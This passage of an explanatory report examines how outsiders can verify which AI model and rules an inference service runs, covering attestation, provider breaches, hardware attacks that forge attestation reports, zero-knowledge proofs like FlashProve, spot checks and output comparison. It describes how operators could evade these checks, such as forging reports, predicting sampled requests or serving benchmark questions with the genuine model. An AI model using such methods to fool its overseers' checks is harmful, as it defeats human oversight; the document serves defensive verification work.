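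| Meta | Unclear | Not fully | External logs of approved machines | The WhatsApp app | Code is covered; startup settings are restricted but not measured |
| Cohere | Full release planned | Cohere says so | Approved values held by Intel | The customer's proxy, with Intel's service on Intel servers | Programs are covered, as are files on the read-only disk of AMD servers |

The largest AI companies are further behind. In June 2025, Anthropic published a design for confidential inference that would protect its customers' data and guard its model weights against theft. OpenAI has published its own white paper, and Miller reports that the company said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Neither company had a general service that let outsiders check the points in the table.

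### Why proof of privacy can miss a change of rules

Meta repaired its startup settings by restricting them to harmless characters, such as letters, digits and dots, and blocking certain dangerous settings by name. It did not add the settings to the measurement. The repair makes it much harder for an insider to slip unapproved code into the machine, but it wouldn't protect the pharmacy's dose limit, because 40 and 60 both consist of permitted characters. A repair meant to stop settings from leaking data may therefore not satisfy a regulator, who would ask whether a setting can change an answer. Nothing suggests that Meta keeps rules about WhatsApp's answers in those settings.

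Private inference does allow the evidence to cover some rules, though. A company that can't read messages outside the protected machine can't filter them there either, so its guardrail has to run inside the machine or on the user's device. On Apple's system, changing a filter on the server would therefore require new software in the public log.

A researcher would still need a written rule to compare the new filter with. Apple has supplied one for privacy, which is that the server deletes a user's data once it has answered, and a researcher can look for code that breaks this rule. To check the pharmacy assistant in the same way, the researcher would need a specification of what it should do at 50 milligrams.

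### Two million bait prompts

Most AI services offer no attestation, so customers rely on the provider's written policy. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that run models. It marks some of these companies as eligible for *Zero Data Retention*, which means they don't routinely store prompts or answers after processing a request.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested such promises between July and November 2026. Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake login credentials. Each link or credential appeared in only one place, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt. Dragos found that intruders were stealing customers' requests at three providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos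 told them. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag.

Some breaches of policy happened without a break-in. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened links from more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. Another company secretly forwarded some of its customers' traffic to a marketplace of AI sellers. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt it handled. The pharmacy operator might make the same kind of change to its system prompt, but here a middleman made it, and the customers may not have known the middleman existed.

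In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter, the gateway, reports that it removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). Some of these endpoints were on the researchers' list, and the rest were a precaution. OpenRouter says that the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it notified all potentially affected customers. It will require validation before it restores any endpoint's eligibility, and it is adapting the bait method to keep testing.

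Bait, such as a planted password, works well against theft because thieves eventually use what they steal. It wouldn't catch a guardrail with the wrong limit, because that error doesn't lead anyone to use the password. Bait also took Dragos months and millions of prompts to reveal what a provider with properly enforced attestation could have shown at the start of each connection.

### Phala's server in bypass mode

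Phala, the company behind dstack, should have been such a provider, since it runs models only inside TEEs. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three companies it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), but Miller, citing a post on X, lists Phala as apparently one of them. OpenRouter had been Phala's main source of traffic, sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day until 11 November and none afterwards.

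Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode meant for testing. The intruder also had to get into systems that the TEE doesn't protect, and Miller, citing Phala's incident report, says the intruder got in through the company's monitoring dashboard. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar cases in which Phala's real traffic passed through software left in development bypass mode.

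Customers' requests still reached the server, so any checks that they or their resellers ran did not block those requests. The pharmacy's app would also let requests through if its developers had made it fetch the attestation report, record a failure and send the question regardless. This design is understandable, because with strict checking every misconfigured server would cause an outage. But a check that never blocks a request doesn't protect users, and they can't tell whether their app would block a request after a failed check.

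Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier incident, on 1 June, in which an attacker used a bug in the company's management interface to change other customers' virtual machines. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a startup script that may have read the secrets those customers had passed to their machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. It says the attestation chain was not affected.

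That is probably true. Since dstack's application hash covers startup scripts, an altered machine should have reported a different hash from the day before, but only customers who compared the two could have noticed.

### NEAR AI's public code

At NEAR AI, another company that sells private inference, the flaw was inside the attested software. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the models on its servers. The vulnerability let an intruder run code on one server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests sent in confidential mode.

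From that server the intruder reached other systems. On one, which belonged to a discontinued chat product, the intruder downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users, and plan and balance details for some of them. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that ran outside the TEE. Logs also exposed two customers' access keys.

NEAR AI says that it closed the access, replaced its credentials, fixed the vulnerability on all its servers and contacted the users it had confirmed were affected. The company notes in its report that confidential computing protects data from the machine's operator and owner, but not from a vulnerability in the program inside. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI* (2026) listed what the company had not disclosed by 10 November, including whether the affected server had handled chats from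 Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses a model hosted by NEAR AI.

Miller puts more of the blame on NEAR AI. The function the intruder abused was meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR AI never set one. A separate flaw in the company's own software let an outside request reach that function.

NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential service so that anyone can verify what is running. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for the service, had reviewed every software image since July. Its reviewers noted in August that the control functions had no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. NEAR AI still hadn't set a password when the intruder arrived. On its page about the incident, teemoon admits that its reviewers missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in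 the proxy.

An attestation report from that server would have accurately identified the published software, with the published settings and no password, and an app comparing hashes would have accepted it. Discovering a security hole in a program does not change its hash. In an assistant with safety rules, an intruder with the same access might also be able to switch off the guardrail.

### Four reviews of Venice

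Venice, a service that resells other companies' models, offers end-to-end encryption that depends on software from Phala and NEAR AI. In November 2026 a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in this encryption. The user's question travels encrypted to the protected machine, but the key that the machine uses to encrypt its answer travels outside that encryption, through Venice's servers. According to Venice's public documentation, its servers rewrite the part of every request that is outside the encryption. An insider, or anyone who broke into those servers, could have arranged to read the answers.

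Four volunteer reviews since March had examined the same source code and missed this weakness. Miller did one of them, and Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace and built his own encryption proxy for Venice, did two. The reviewers knew the technology well. The weakness was in how two companies' systems fitted together, so even a genuine hash of either system couldn't have revealed it.

Few professionals did the same work as the volunteers, and Miller knew of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers this software. But Apple offers $50,000 to $1 million for findings about Private Cloud Compute. Meta hired professional auditors before launch and had to answer each of their findings, whereas nobody had to act on teemoon's correct and public warning.

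The smaller companies have few customers to pay for such work. Providers that use TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. November is also a poor basis for judging whether TEEs make a service safer, because a handful of small providers could look good or bad by chance. A regulator who wanted to rely on attestation for the medication assistant would have to budget for people to read the code at every release, and would need the power to block a release until the operator had dealt with the problems they found.

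## Can an operator who owns the hardware forge the evidence?

An attestation report from NEAR AI's breached server would have been true, because the flawed software it identified really was running. An operator who can open the server's case may be able to make the report false. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and, using a device built from $159 of parts, obtained a valid report with the measurement of a trusted one. An attacker could have put any backdoor in the untrusted machine.

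Businesses that buy confidential computing mostly worry that the cloud company will look at their data. That company owns the machines, but it has many customers and a reputation to lose, and a rogue employee would have to reach the right server unnoticed. The pharmacy chain could forge the evidence much more easily if it keeps the servers in its own building. It can open them whenever it likes, work on them for as long as it needs and order its technicians to help. It also has a motive, because it saves money each time a patient's question doesn't go to a pharmacist. If it rents the servers from Microsoft instead, it needs help from someone at Microsoft.

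### What the chip makers say they cover

A chip maker publishes a *threat model*, which sets out the attacks its design should withstand. AMD's includes attacks by the hypervisor and the cloud company's other software, but excludes tampering with the memory on the motherboard. AMD explained this exclusion in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to researchers who had tampered with the memory. AMD said it would release no fix. Four weeks later another team published a different physical attack, and AMD repeated its position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also kept physical attacks of this type out of scope in its *TEE.fail* (2025).

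Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA had received the findings in June 2025, had acknowledged them, and was preparing a public statement.

The makers are consistent, since they excluded these attacks before anyone demonstrated them. But De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, and a provider always has access to its own machines. An Ars Technica article republished by Wombatech (2025) criticised exaggerated promises by large and small companies that build on the technology. A regulator has to go by the threat model, and AMD and Intel both exclude the attack that the pharmacy chain is best placed to carry out.

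### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In the year to September 2026, researchers published at least four physical attacks that got around the chips' memory encryption, which is meant to make a server's memory useless to anyone who taps or alters it. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with the older DDR4 memory. A team led by KU Leuven developed Battering RAM, which uses a $50 device (SecurityWeek, *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*). TEE.fail, which Intel describes as an extension of WireTap, and DDRop worked on DDR5, the type in current cloud servers. Two further attacks on AMD, Fabricked and Mior, needed no physical access.

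| Attack | Products affected | What the attacker needed | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Physical access and a $50 device | AMD's processor attested a virtual machine with a backdoor as genuine |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA's confidential mode | About three minutes with the machine, control of its operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Attackers could recover Intel attestation keys |
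| Fabricked, April 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Forged reports |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit, control of the server's software and $159 of parts | Forged reports on Intel TDX |
| Mior, September 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Forged reports |

The result for Battering RAM comes from Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, and the three-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists TEE.fail as also recovering attestation keys from AMD's chips, but AMD's bulletin describes only a loss of confidentiality. The DDRop team reports forging evidence on Intel's chips but not on AMD's, where the attack could interfere with protected virtual machines.

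Cost now stops few people from obtaining this equipment. Before TEE.fail, published estimates of its price reached about $170,000. DDRop costs $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding design and assembly labour, and the team has published its board designs and firmware, so nobody has to repeat the design work. The pharmacy chain would spend more than $159 on a few days of pharmacists' sign-offs.

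TDX has two modes of memory protection, which Intel (2026) calls logical integrity and cryptographic integrity. Under logical integrity, the default, DDRop let the researchers read another customer's virtual machine without changing that customer's attestation status. Cryptographic integrity prevents this, but it does not stop attackers from forging the report of a virtual machine they launched themselves. A cloud customer can therefore gain a lot from cryptographic integrity, but a patient gains very little, because the pharmacy chain itself would have launched the virtual machine with the wrong dose limit.

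### What a forged report gets past

Suppose version 8, with its limit of 20 milligrams, is in force, but the chain runs a program with a limit of 60 and forges reports that contain version 8's measurement. A forged report passes every check from the worked amendment. It includes the new nonce that the patient's app sent, its measurement is in the public log with three valid signatures, and version 8 is current. The app then encrypts the patient's question with the key in the report, but that key belongs to the program with the limit of 60.

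The key broker fails too, because it releases the decryption key for the weights to any server with the right report. The chain therefore gets the model it needs and can also copy the weights it was only supposed to license. A genuine report from the GPU doesn't help either, because outsiders rely on the measured software in the virtual machine to use that GPU and no other.

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single altered server. Whoever holds the key can sign reports on any computer, even one without a TEE, for any number of fake machines. Checkers have a partial defence, because they can often tell which chip's key signed a report. If one chip appeared to be answering every patient in the country, that should raise suspicion, but the chain could avoid this by stealing keys from several of its servers.

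### Which of these flaws have fixes

Fabricked and Mior fall inside AMD's threat model, since the attacker controls only the host's software. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, by researchers at ETH Zurich, succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to describe the same flaw, lists firmware fixes released in November and December 2025 for server processors, months before the public disclosure. It also gives the minimum firmware version that a checker should look for in the attestation report. Because AMD's signing key depends on the patch level, a server with the old firmware can't sign as if it had the new one. Apps are therefore protected from that flaw if they require the minimum version, but not if they accept any genuine AMD signature.

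*Mior (2026)* came from the same project and broke SEV-SNP again through the same part of the processor. Minimum versions therefore need regular updates, and until a fix arrives, an outsider can only stop accepting the affected processors.

The physical attacks are harder to repair. KU Leuven (2025) said that Battering RAM could not easily be fixed because the weakness is in the hardware's architecture, and that an attacker could carry it out without leaving a trace. Intel's stronger mode gives some protection against it on newer Xeon processors. But AMD has fixed at least one physical flaw without new hardware. The flaw let attackers run unauthorised code on AMD's security processor, and AMD fixed it although the attack was outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls the December 2025 update an extra layer of defence.

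### The maker's keys

All of this assumes an honest chip maker. AMD certifies each chip's key, so anyone who stole AMD's certifying key could certify a key that belongs to no chip and use it to sign any measurement. A government could try to order AMD to certify such a key. The patient's app would accept the forged measurement, much as browsers accepted DigiNotar's forged Google certificate.

A public log of certificates would help less for chips than it does for websites, whose owners can spot false entries. A false chip certificate would add one more serial number to a list of millions, and the chip's supposed owner would be the one committing the fraud.

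Makers can revoke a chip's certificate once they learn that someone has extracted its key. A chain that stole the key from its own server would be unlikely to report the theft, so the maker would have to find out another way, perhaps from a whistleblower or an implausible amount of traffic. But if a maker revoked the certificates of every server the chain owns, by mistake or on a government's orders, the medication assistant would stop working for every patient whose app performs the check.

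The hardware maker's position matters most when the maker also operates the service. Apple designs the chips in its Private Cloud Compute servers, approves the software and runs the service. Its hardware evidence protects well against intruders and rogue employees. If Apple itself decided to break the rules, outsiders would have the public log and researchers' inspection of the software, but no hardware signature independent of Apple.

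The signatures also depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, which processor and GPU makers use to sign reports and eMudhra uses too. Nobody has published a practical way to work out a chip's private key from its public certificate if the key is properly random. A large enough quantum computer would make this possible, and a new mathematical attack could too. Receipts that patients had kept for years would then lose their value as evidence, unless someone had put them in a public log before the method existed. Intel (2026), in a security report on its platforms, claims to be the first processor maker to implement cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. Replacing the scheme in the attestation report would also require changes to the certificates and to every app that checks them.

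Careless use of cryptography has caused trouble before any mathematical advance has. In February 2025 Google disclosed that AMD's processors used an insecure hash function to check the signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. According to Unmitigated Risk, this meant someone could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP.

### Evidence from two makers

An outsider could require reports from hardware made by two different companies and accept an answer only if both reports are valid. If each company's chips had a one-in-ten chance of a usable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that an attacker could break both would be one in a hundred.

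Apple's arrangement in Google's data centres relies on this for some components. TeeDAO's mixed committee of servers is a research design.

Requiring reports from two chip makers helps against a bug in one company's firmware, a stolen certifying key or a government order to one maker. It is much less convincing against an owner who can physically tamper with the hardware, because TEE.fail and DDRop affected both Intel and AMD and the flaws are clearly related. The two reports also have to cover the same computation. Otherwise, the operator could present a genuine report from an idle AMD server alongside a forged one from the Intel server that answers patients.

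### Proof that a machine is in a particular place

The pharmacy chain can't easily open its servers if they are in a reputable cloud company's building, so proving where they are is useful. One way is to keep a register that links each chip's identity to a known site. Apple's ledger of Google machines does this for one service.

Another is to time the machine's replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a trusted computer sends a nonce and receives the signed reply after $t$ seconds, the machine is at most

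$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2}$$

kilometres away. A reply within a millisecond puts it within 100 kilometres. Signing has to be quick, though. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, producing an attestation report took about a tenth of a second, which would allow a distance of 10,000 kilometres. The machine would need to answer with a key that an earlier report had already tied to it.

Timing can't distinguish two buildings on the same street, and an operator with a stolen key can answer from a laptop near the approved site. A register of chips is more precise, but somebody has to visit the site to record which chips are there. Neither method helps if the approved site belongs to the chain.

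### Seals, enclosures and inspectors

Banks keep their payment keys in hardware security modules, small devices whose better models erase the keys when someone opens or drills into the case. The same idea would work for AI servers in principle, but a server with several GPUs is far larger, gives off kilowatts of heat and needs repairs. Its enclosure would have to admit coolant and technicians without giving the owner access.

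Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD was building a defence against tampering into the back of its Versal Gen 2 silicon. Versal chips are reprogrammable and separate from the EPYC processors in cloud servers. The defence also wouldn't stop an attack on the memory outside the chip.

Apple goes further with its own servers. In 2024 it said that it takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals each server and switches on a tamper sensor, then checks the machine again when it arrives at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server receives the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks. This would probably defeat a device interposed in the supply chain. To protect patients, someone other than the pharmacy would have to control an equivalent procedure.

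Inspection during operation is weaker. The DDRop team says its device takes minutes to install, so the chain could remove it before an announced visit. A surprise visit may still miss it. If the chain has altered one server out of 50 and the inspector opens five, the chance of missing it is

$$1 - \frac{5}{50} = 90\%$$

and a chain that stole a key last year has nothing left in the building to find. Seals and cameras that record every opening of a case are more useful, because they cover the time between visits. The inspector has to fit them before the chain first gets the server, and the app should reject any chip that the inspector hasn't registered.

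### Chips built for verification

Intel and AMD added attestation to general-purpose processors, which have to be fast and hold a lot of memory. Dalrymple, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, and others have suggested instead putting a small, dedicated secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that responds to tampering, to check the agreed rules. This is still a proposal, but open designs for simpler security chips exist, and one of them, the Google-backed OpenTitan, is used in commercial products.

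Outsiders can check an open design for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses. They still have to confirm that the factory built the chip to that design, and a chip can't be hashed or rebuilt bit for bit like a program. The regulator could buy far more chips than it needs, pick some at random and have a laboratory cut them open and photograph the circuits. This inspection destroys the samples, so it gives only statistical evidence about the chips that go into servers. It is practical for a small, simple chip but nearly impossible for a modern processor with tens of billions of transistors.

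## Can the check be made without trusting the hardware?

The pharmacy chain may be able to forge an attestation report by tampering with its own server, but tampering doesn't help it forge a mathematical proof. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the chain could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The patient's app would check the proof by calculation, so it wouldn't matter who made the server's chips or who had opened its case. The main obstacle is that proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it. Statistical checks take less computing, and compare a service's answers, or signals from inside the model, with those of a reference copy.

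### How a proof ties an answer to one set of weights

The operator does step 1 once for each model, and the other steps for each request.

1. The operator encodes the weights as a longer list of numbers, in such a way that changing a single weight changes a large share of the list. It arranges the list in a hash tree, like the one in a transparency log, and publishes the root. This root is the *commitment*. Random numbers mixed into the list stop the commitment from revealing anything, as a salt does for a prompt.
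2. The model answers a question. The operator's software records the intermediate results, such as every matrix multiplication and every rounding, and commits to this record too.
3. The software derives random tests from a hash of everything the operator has committed to so far. The operator can't adjust the record to suit the tests, because any change to the record would change the tests.
4. The software works out the results of the tests and attaches the few entries from the committed lists that a checker needs, each with an inclusion proof. Random masking numbers hide the real values.
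5. The patient's app checks the results against the commitment, the question and the answer.

These tests work because it can be much easier to check a calculation than to do it. A language model mostly multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the operator reports that $A$ times $B$ equals $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

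The checker picks a random column of numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $r$ is $(1, 2)$, both come to $(63, 143)$. If the operator had changed the 50 in $C$ to 51, $Cr$ would be $(63, 145)$ and the test would fail. The test would miss that change only if the second number in $r$ were zero, which practically never happens because the checker draws from an enormous range. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes 75 million multiplications, while multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes 125 billion. Real proof systems use more elaborate tests of the same kind, in which the checker never sees the matrices.

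### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that its staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the motive is that users can't reliably tell from the text alone which model wrote it, even when the answer is good. Proof of which version of a model is running would also let an auditor tell whether users were getting the model it had tested. Participants at a workshop on AI verification gave this kind of proof a lot of attention, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes it as feasible with current methods.

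The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, the work was manageable because only about 17 billion of those weights are active at a time. In many of Maverick's layers, a router picks one of 128 specialised sub-networks for each token, and a further sub-network handles every token. FlashProve proves the calculations of the sub-networks that ran and proves that the router chose correctly, without revealing its choices.

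The team ran the prover on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, and got these results:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving one request of 1,024 tokens | 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 such requests together | 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof without a GPU | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

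The rate of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the question. In a test that covered every reply token, the rate was about 39 a second when counting only those tokens.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to read the same requests. At the heaviest load tested, it took 94 times as much. Models usually need more GPU time to write a token than to read one, so the ratio would probably be lower for a request with a long answer. Even so, the prototype is a large improvement on VerInf, an earlier open-source system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model on a small desktop machine. VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took another 17.7 hours.

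FlashProve has restrictions that would matter to a commercial service. A request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, including the question, any system prompt and the answer. The model also has to do its arithmetic in whole numbers, so the team converted a public copy of Maverick compressed to 4 bits per weight. Commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which round differently. If an operator answered patients with the floating-point version and generated proofs with the whole-number one, the two would sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest answer could fail the check.

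Anthropic's design also sends the answer before the proof, which separate machines produce later, so a user may act on a bad answer before learning that it is false. The pharmacy assistant could wait for the proof before answering. If a GPU were free, the patient would get a proved answer in about 75 seconds, which is quick compared with waiting for a pharmacist.

### What one proof establishes

For each token $y_i$ that a proof covers, the statement is that the operator knows weights $W$ and random numbers $r$ for which

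$$c = \text{Commit}(W, r) \quad\text{and}\quad y_i = \arg\max_w \; f_W(x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})_w$$

Here $c$ is the published commitment, $x$ is the text the model read, and $f_W$ gives the model's score for each possible next token $w$. In words, the committed model scored this token highest, given this text and the answer so far.

In the main test, each proof covered only the first token of the reply. A patient with such a proof would know that the committed model began its answer with "Yes", but would have no evidence about the rest. The team also tested proofs that covered every token of the reply and found no measurable increase in proving time. This makes sense because a model computes its scores for all positions in a finished text at once. An operator should therefore always prove the full reply.

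Most chatbots choose tokens partly at random, which doesn't fit this statement. A service would have to turn off random sampling or extend the proof to cover the random numbers. For instance, it could generate them from a number that the patient's app supplies, so that the operator couldn't keep resampling until it got an answer it liked.

The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove three properties of the method: an honest proof passes, a false statement has almost no chance of passing, and a proof reveals nothing about the weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude helped build the system, and that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's design choices can be hard to audit.

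*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes gaps in those guarantees. FlashProve has two programs for checking proofs. The theorem applies to the slow one, which is written in Lean. The fast one, written in C++ for everyday use, agreed with the slow one on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same method, so somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. A regulator could use the fast program routinely and the Lean program for disputes.

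The software that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't cause the checker to accept a false statement, since the checker doesn't rely on that software, but it could leak information about the weights. The operator therefore has more reason to worry about such a bug than the patient does.

FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says protect it against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The elliptic-curve signatures in attestation reports lack that protection.

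### Other systems and lighter proofs

Until recently, proving a language model's work was very slow. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on one processor core. In August 2026, a start-up called Attestable announced a system that handles requests of up to 16,000 tokens, far longer than FlashProve allows. Like FlashProve, it needs whole-number matrix multiplication, and the company describes its speed figures as early results.

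*NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's calculation one layer at a time. The output of layer 5 is the input of layer 6, so both proofs must refer to the same commitment to those numbers. Otherwise the operator could prove layer 5 honestly and then start layer 6 from different numbers. Several machines can prove different layers at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total work. DeepProve, from the company Lagrange Labs, covers all the tokens a model generates in reply to a prompt, whereas much earlier work covered only part of the calculation or a single step.

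A check can also give up some certainty for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator commits to the record of a calculation in a hash tree. The checker then picks random paths through the calculation, from the output back to the input, and the operator reveals only the entries on those paths. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, this cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds.

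The method relies on two different models producing different numbers almost everywhere in their computations, so checking nearly any path through the computation would expose a substitution. The fewer numbers an operator falsifies, the less likely a random path is to reach one of them. The method therefore suits a customer who suspects that a cheaper model has been substituted better than a regulator who suspects a small, precise change.

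*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a check for services that compute on data they can't read. The user can hide a few test tokens with known correct results in a request, and the server can't tell them apart from the rest. On Llama-2-7B, this was about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof. But the method assumes that the service already computes on hidden data, which is slow, and correct results on the test tokens are weaker evidence than a proof of the whole calculation.

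### Proving one answer in a hundred

An outsider could demand full proofs for only a random sample of answers. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes this to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, compress a model too far or bill for tokens they never produced.

With FlashProve's figures, proving 1% of requests would add between 72% and 94% to the GPU time that the service spends reading requests. If the operator cheats on a share $q$ of its $N$ answers and the outsider checks a share $a$, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

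$$1 - (1 - aq)^N \approx 1 - e^{-aqN}$$

This is how it works out when the outsider checks 1%:

| Share of answers that are false | Chance of catching one among 10,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 63% | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 300,000 |

In every row, the operator can give about 300 false answers before the chance of catching it reaches 95%. Cheating less often only spreads those answers over a longer period. On average, the operator would give 100 false answers before one was checked.

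The pharmacy chain's raised limit would fall in the bottom row, because few patients ask about doses between 40 and 60 milligrams. If the chain answers 10,000 questions a day and one in a thousand is about such a dose, random checks would take 30 days to have a 95% chance of catching a false answer. Because the regulator knows which rule it is worried about, it could instead demand proofs for every answer that mentions the painkiller. If these make up 1% of all answers, this would take as many proofs as the random checks, and the first false answer would fail its check.

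A service of this size could even prove every request. One H100 produces a batch of 24 proofs in 223 seconds, so it would need about 15 minutes for 100 proofs and about 26 hours for 10,000. Two GPUs could finish the 10,000 within a day. A company with a billion requests a day would need more than 1,000 GPUs to prove 1% of them, and more than 100,000 to prove them all.

Spot checks work only if the operator can't predict which requests will be checked. The operator first has to commit to every question and answer, for example by having the patient's app keep a signed copy. Someone else then draws the random numbers that select the requests. If the operator chose the sample or knew it in advance, it could run the approved model for those requests and the altered one for the rest. A missing proof also has to count as a failed check, or the operator could claim a server fault whenever a request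 it ran on the altered model is selected.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal signals

An auditor who has the model's weights can check its output without cryptographic proofs. TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, uses the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For every 32 tokens, the operator packs the 128 largest values from the last layer into a 258-byte fingerprint. For the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, storing all the last layer's values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The auditor runs its own copy of the model over the finished text, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. A tolerance allows for rounding differences between GPUs.

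In their tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that it generated it. The pharmacy chain could write the answer about 50 milligrams with any model, run the approved model over the result and submit a valid fingerprint. This saves a provider little money, since it still has to run the expensive model, but an operator that wants to change a rule would accept the extra cost.

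In *DiFR* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues check a model's output by fixing the random numbers used for sampling. The operator and the auditor use the same numbers, so an honest operator has almost no freedom in which token comes next, and the auditor can compare tokens directly. This method distinguished a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A second method, based on activations, needed only two tokens.

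In either case, the auditor needs the weights and the exact text the model read, including the system prompt. A regulator might obtain both under a confidentiality agreement, but a patient couldn't.

### Comparing a service's answers with a reference copy

An outsider can test a service without the operator's cooperation by asking it and a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times, then checking whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their test detected a changed model 77.4% of the time in the median case, with about 10 answers per question. When they tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Such a difference can come from compression or a software bug as well as from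 deliberate substitution.

An operator can weaken the test by cheating less often. If it uses a different model for a share $q$ of its answers, the answers follow a mixture of the right distribution $P$ and the wrong one $Q$, and the mixture's distance from $P$ is

$$\|(1-q)P + qQ - P\| = q\,\|Q - P\|$$

The random error in such a test shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers. Detecting the substitution of 10% of answers therefore takes about 100 times as many answers as detecting the substitution of all of them, and detecting 1% takes about 10,000 times as many. Proofs do much better because a single false answer fails the check, so the outsider doesn't have to notice a shift in the average.

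Will Cai, Tianneng Shi and colleagues tested methods of this kind against an operator that tries to evade them, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Tests on text alone needed many questions and were unreliable when the operator substituted a compressed copy of the same model, or used the substitute for only some requests. An operator that recognised questions from a well-known benchmark could answer those with the real model. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them, and ordinary rounding differences make the comparison less exact. Cai and colleagues turned to trusted execution environments for a stronger check, but these require trusting hardware that its owner may have opened.

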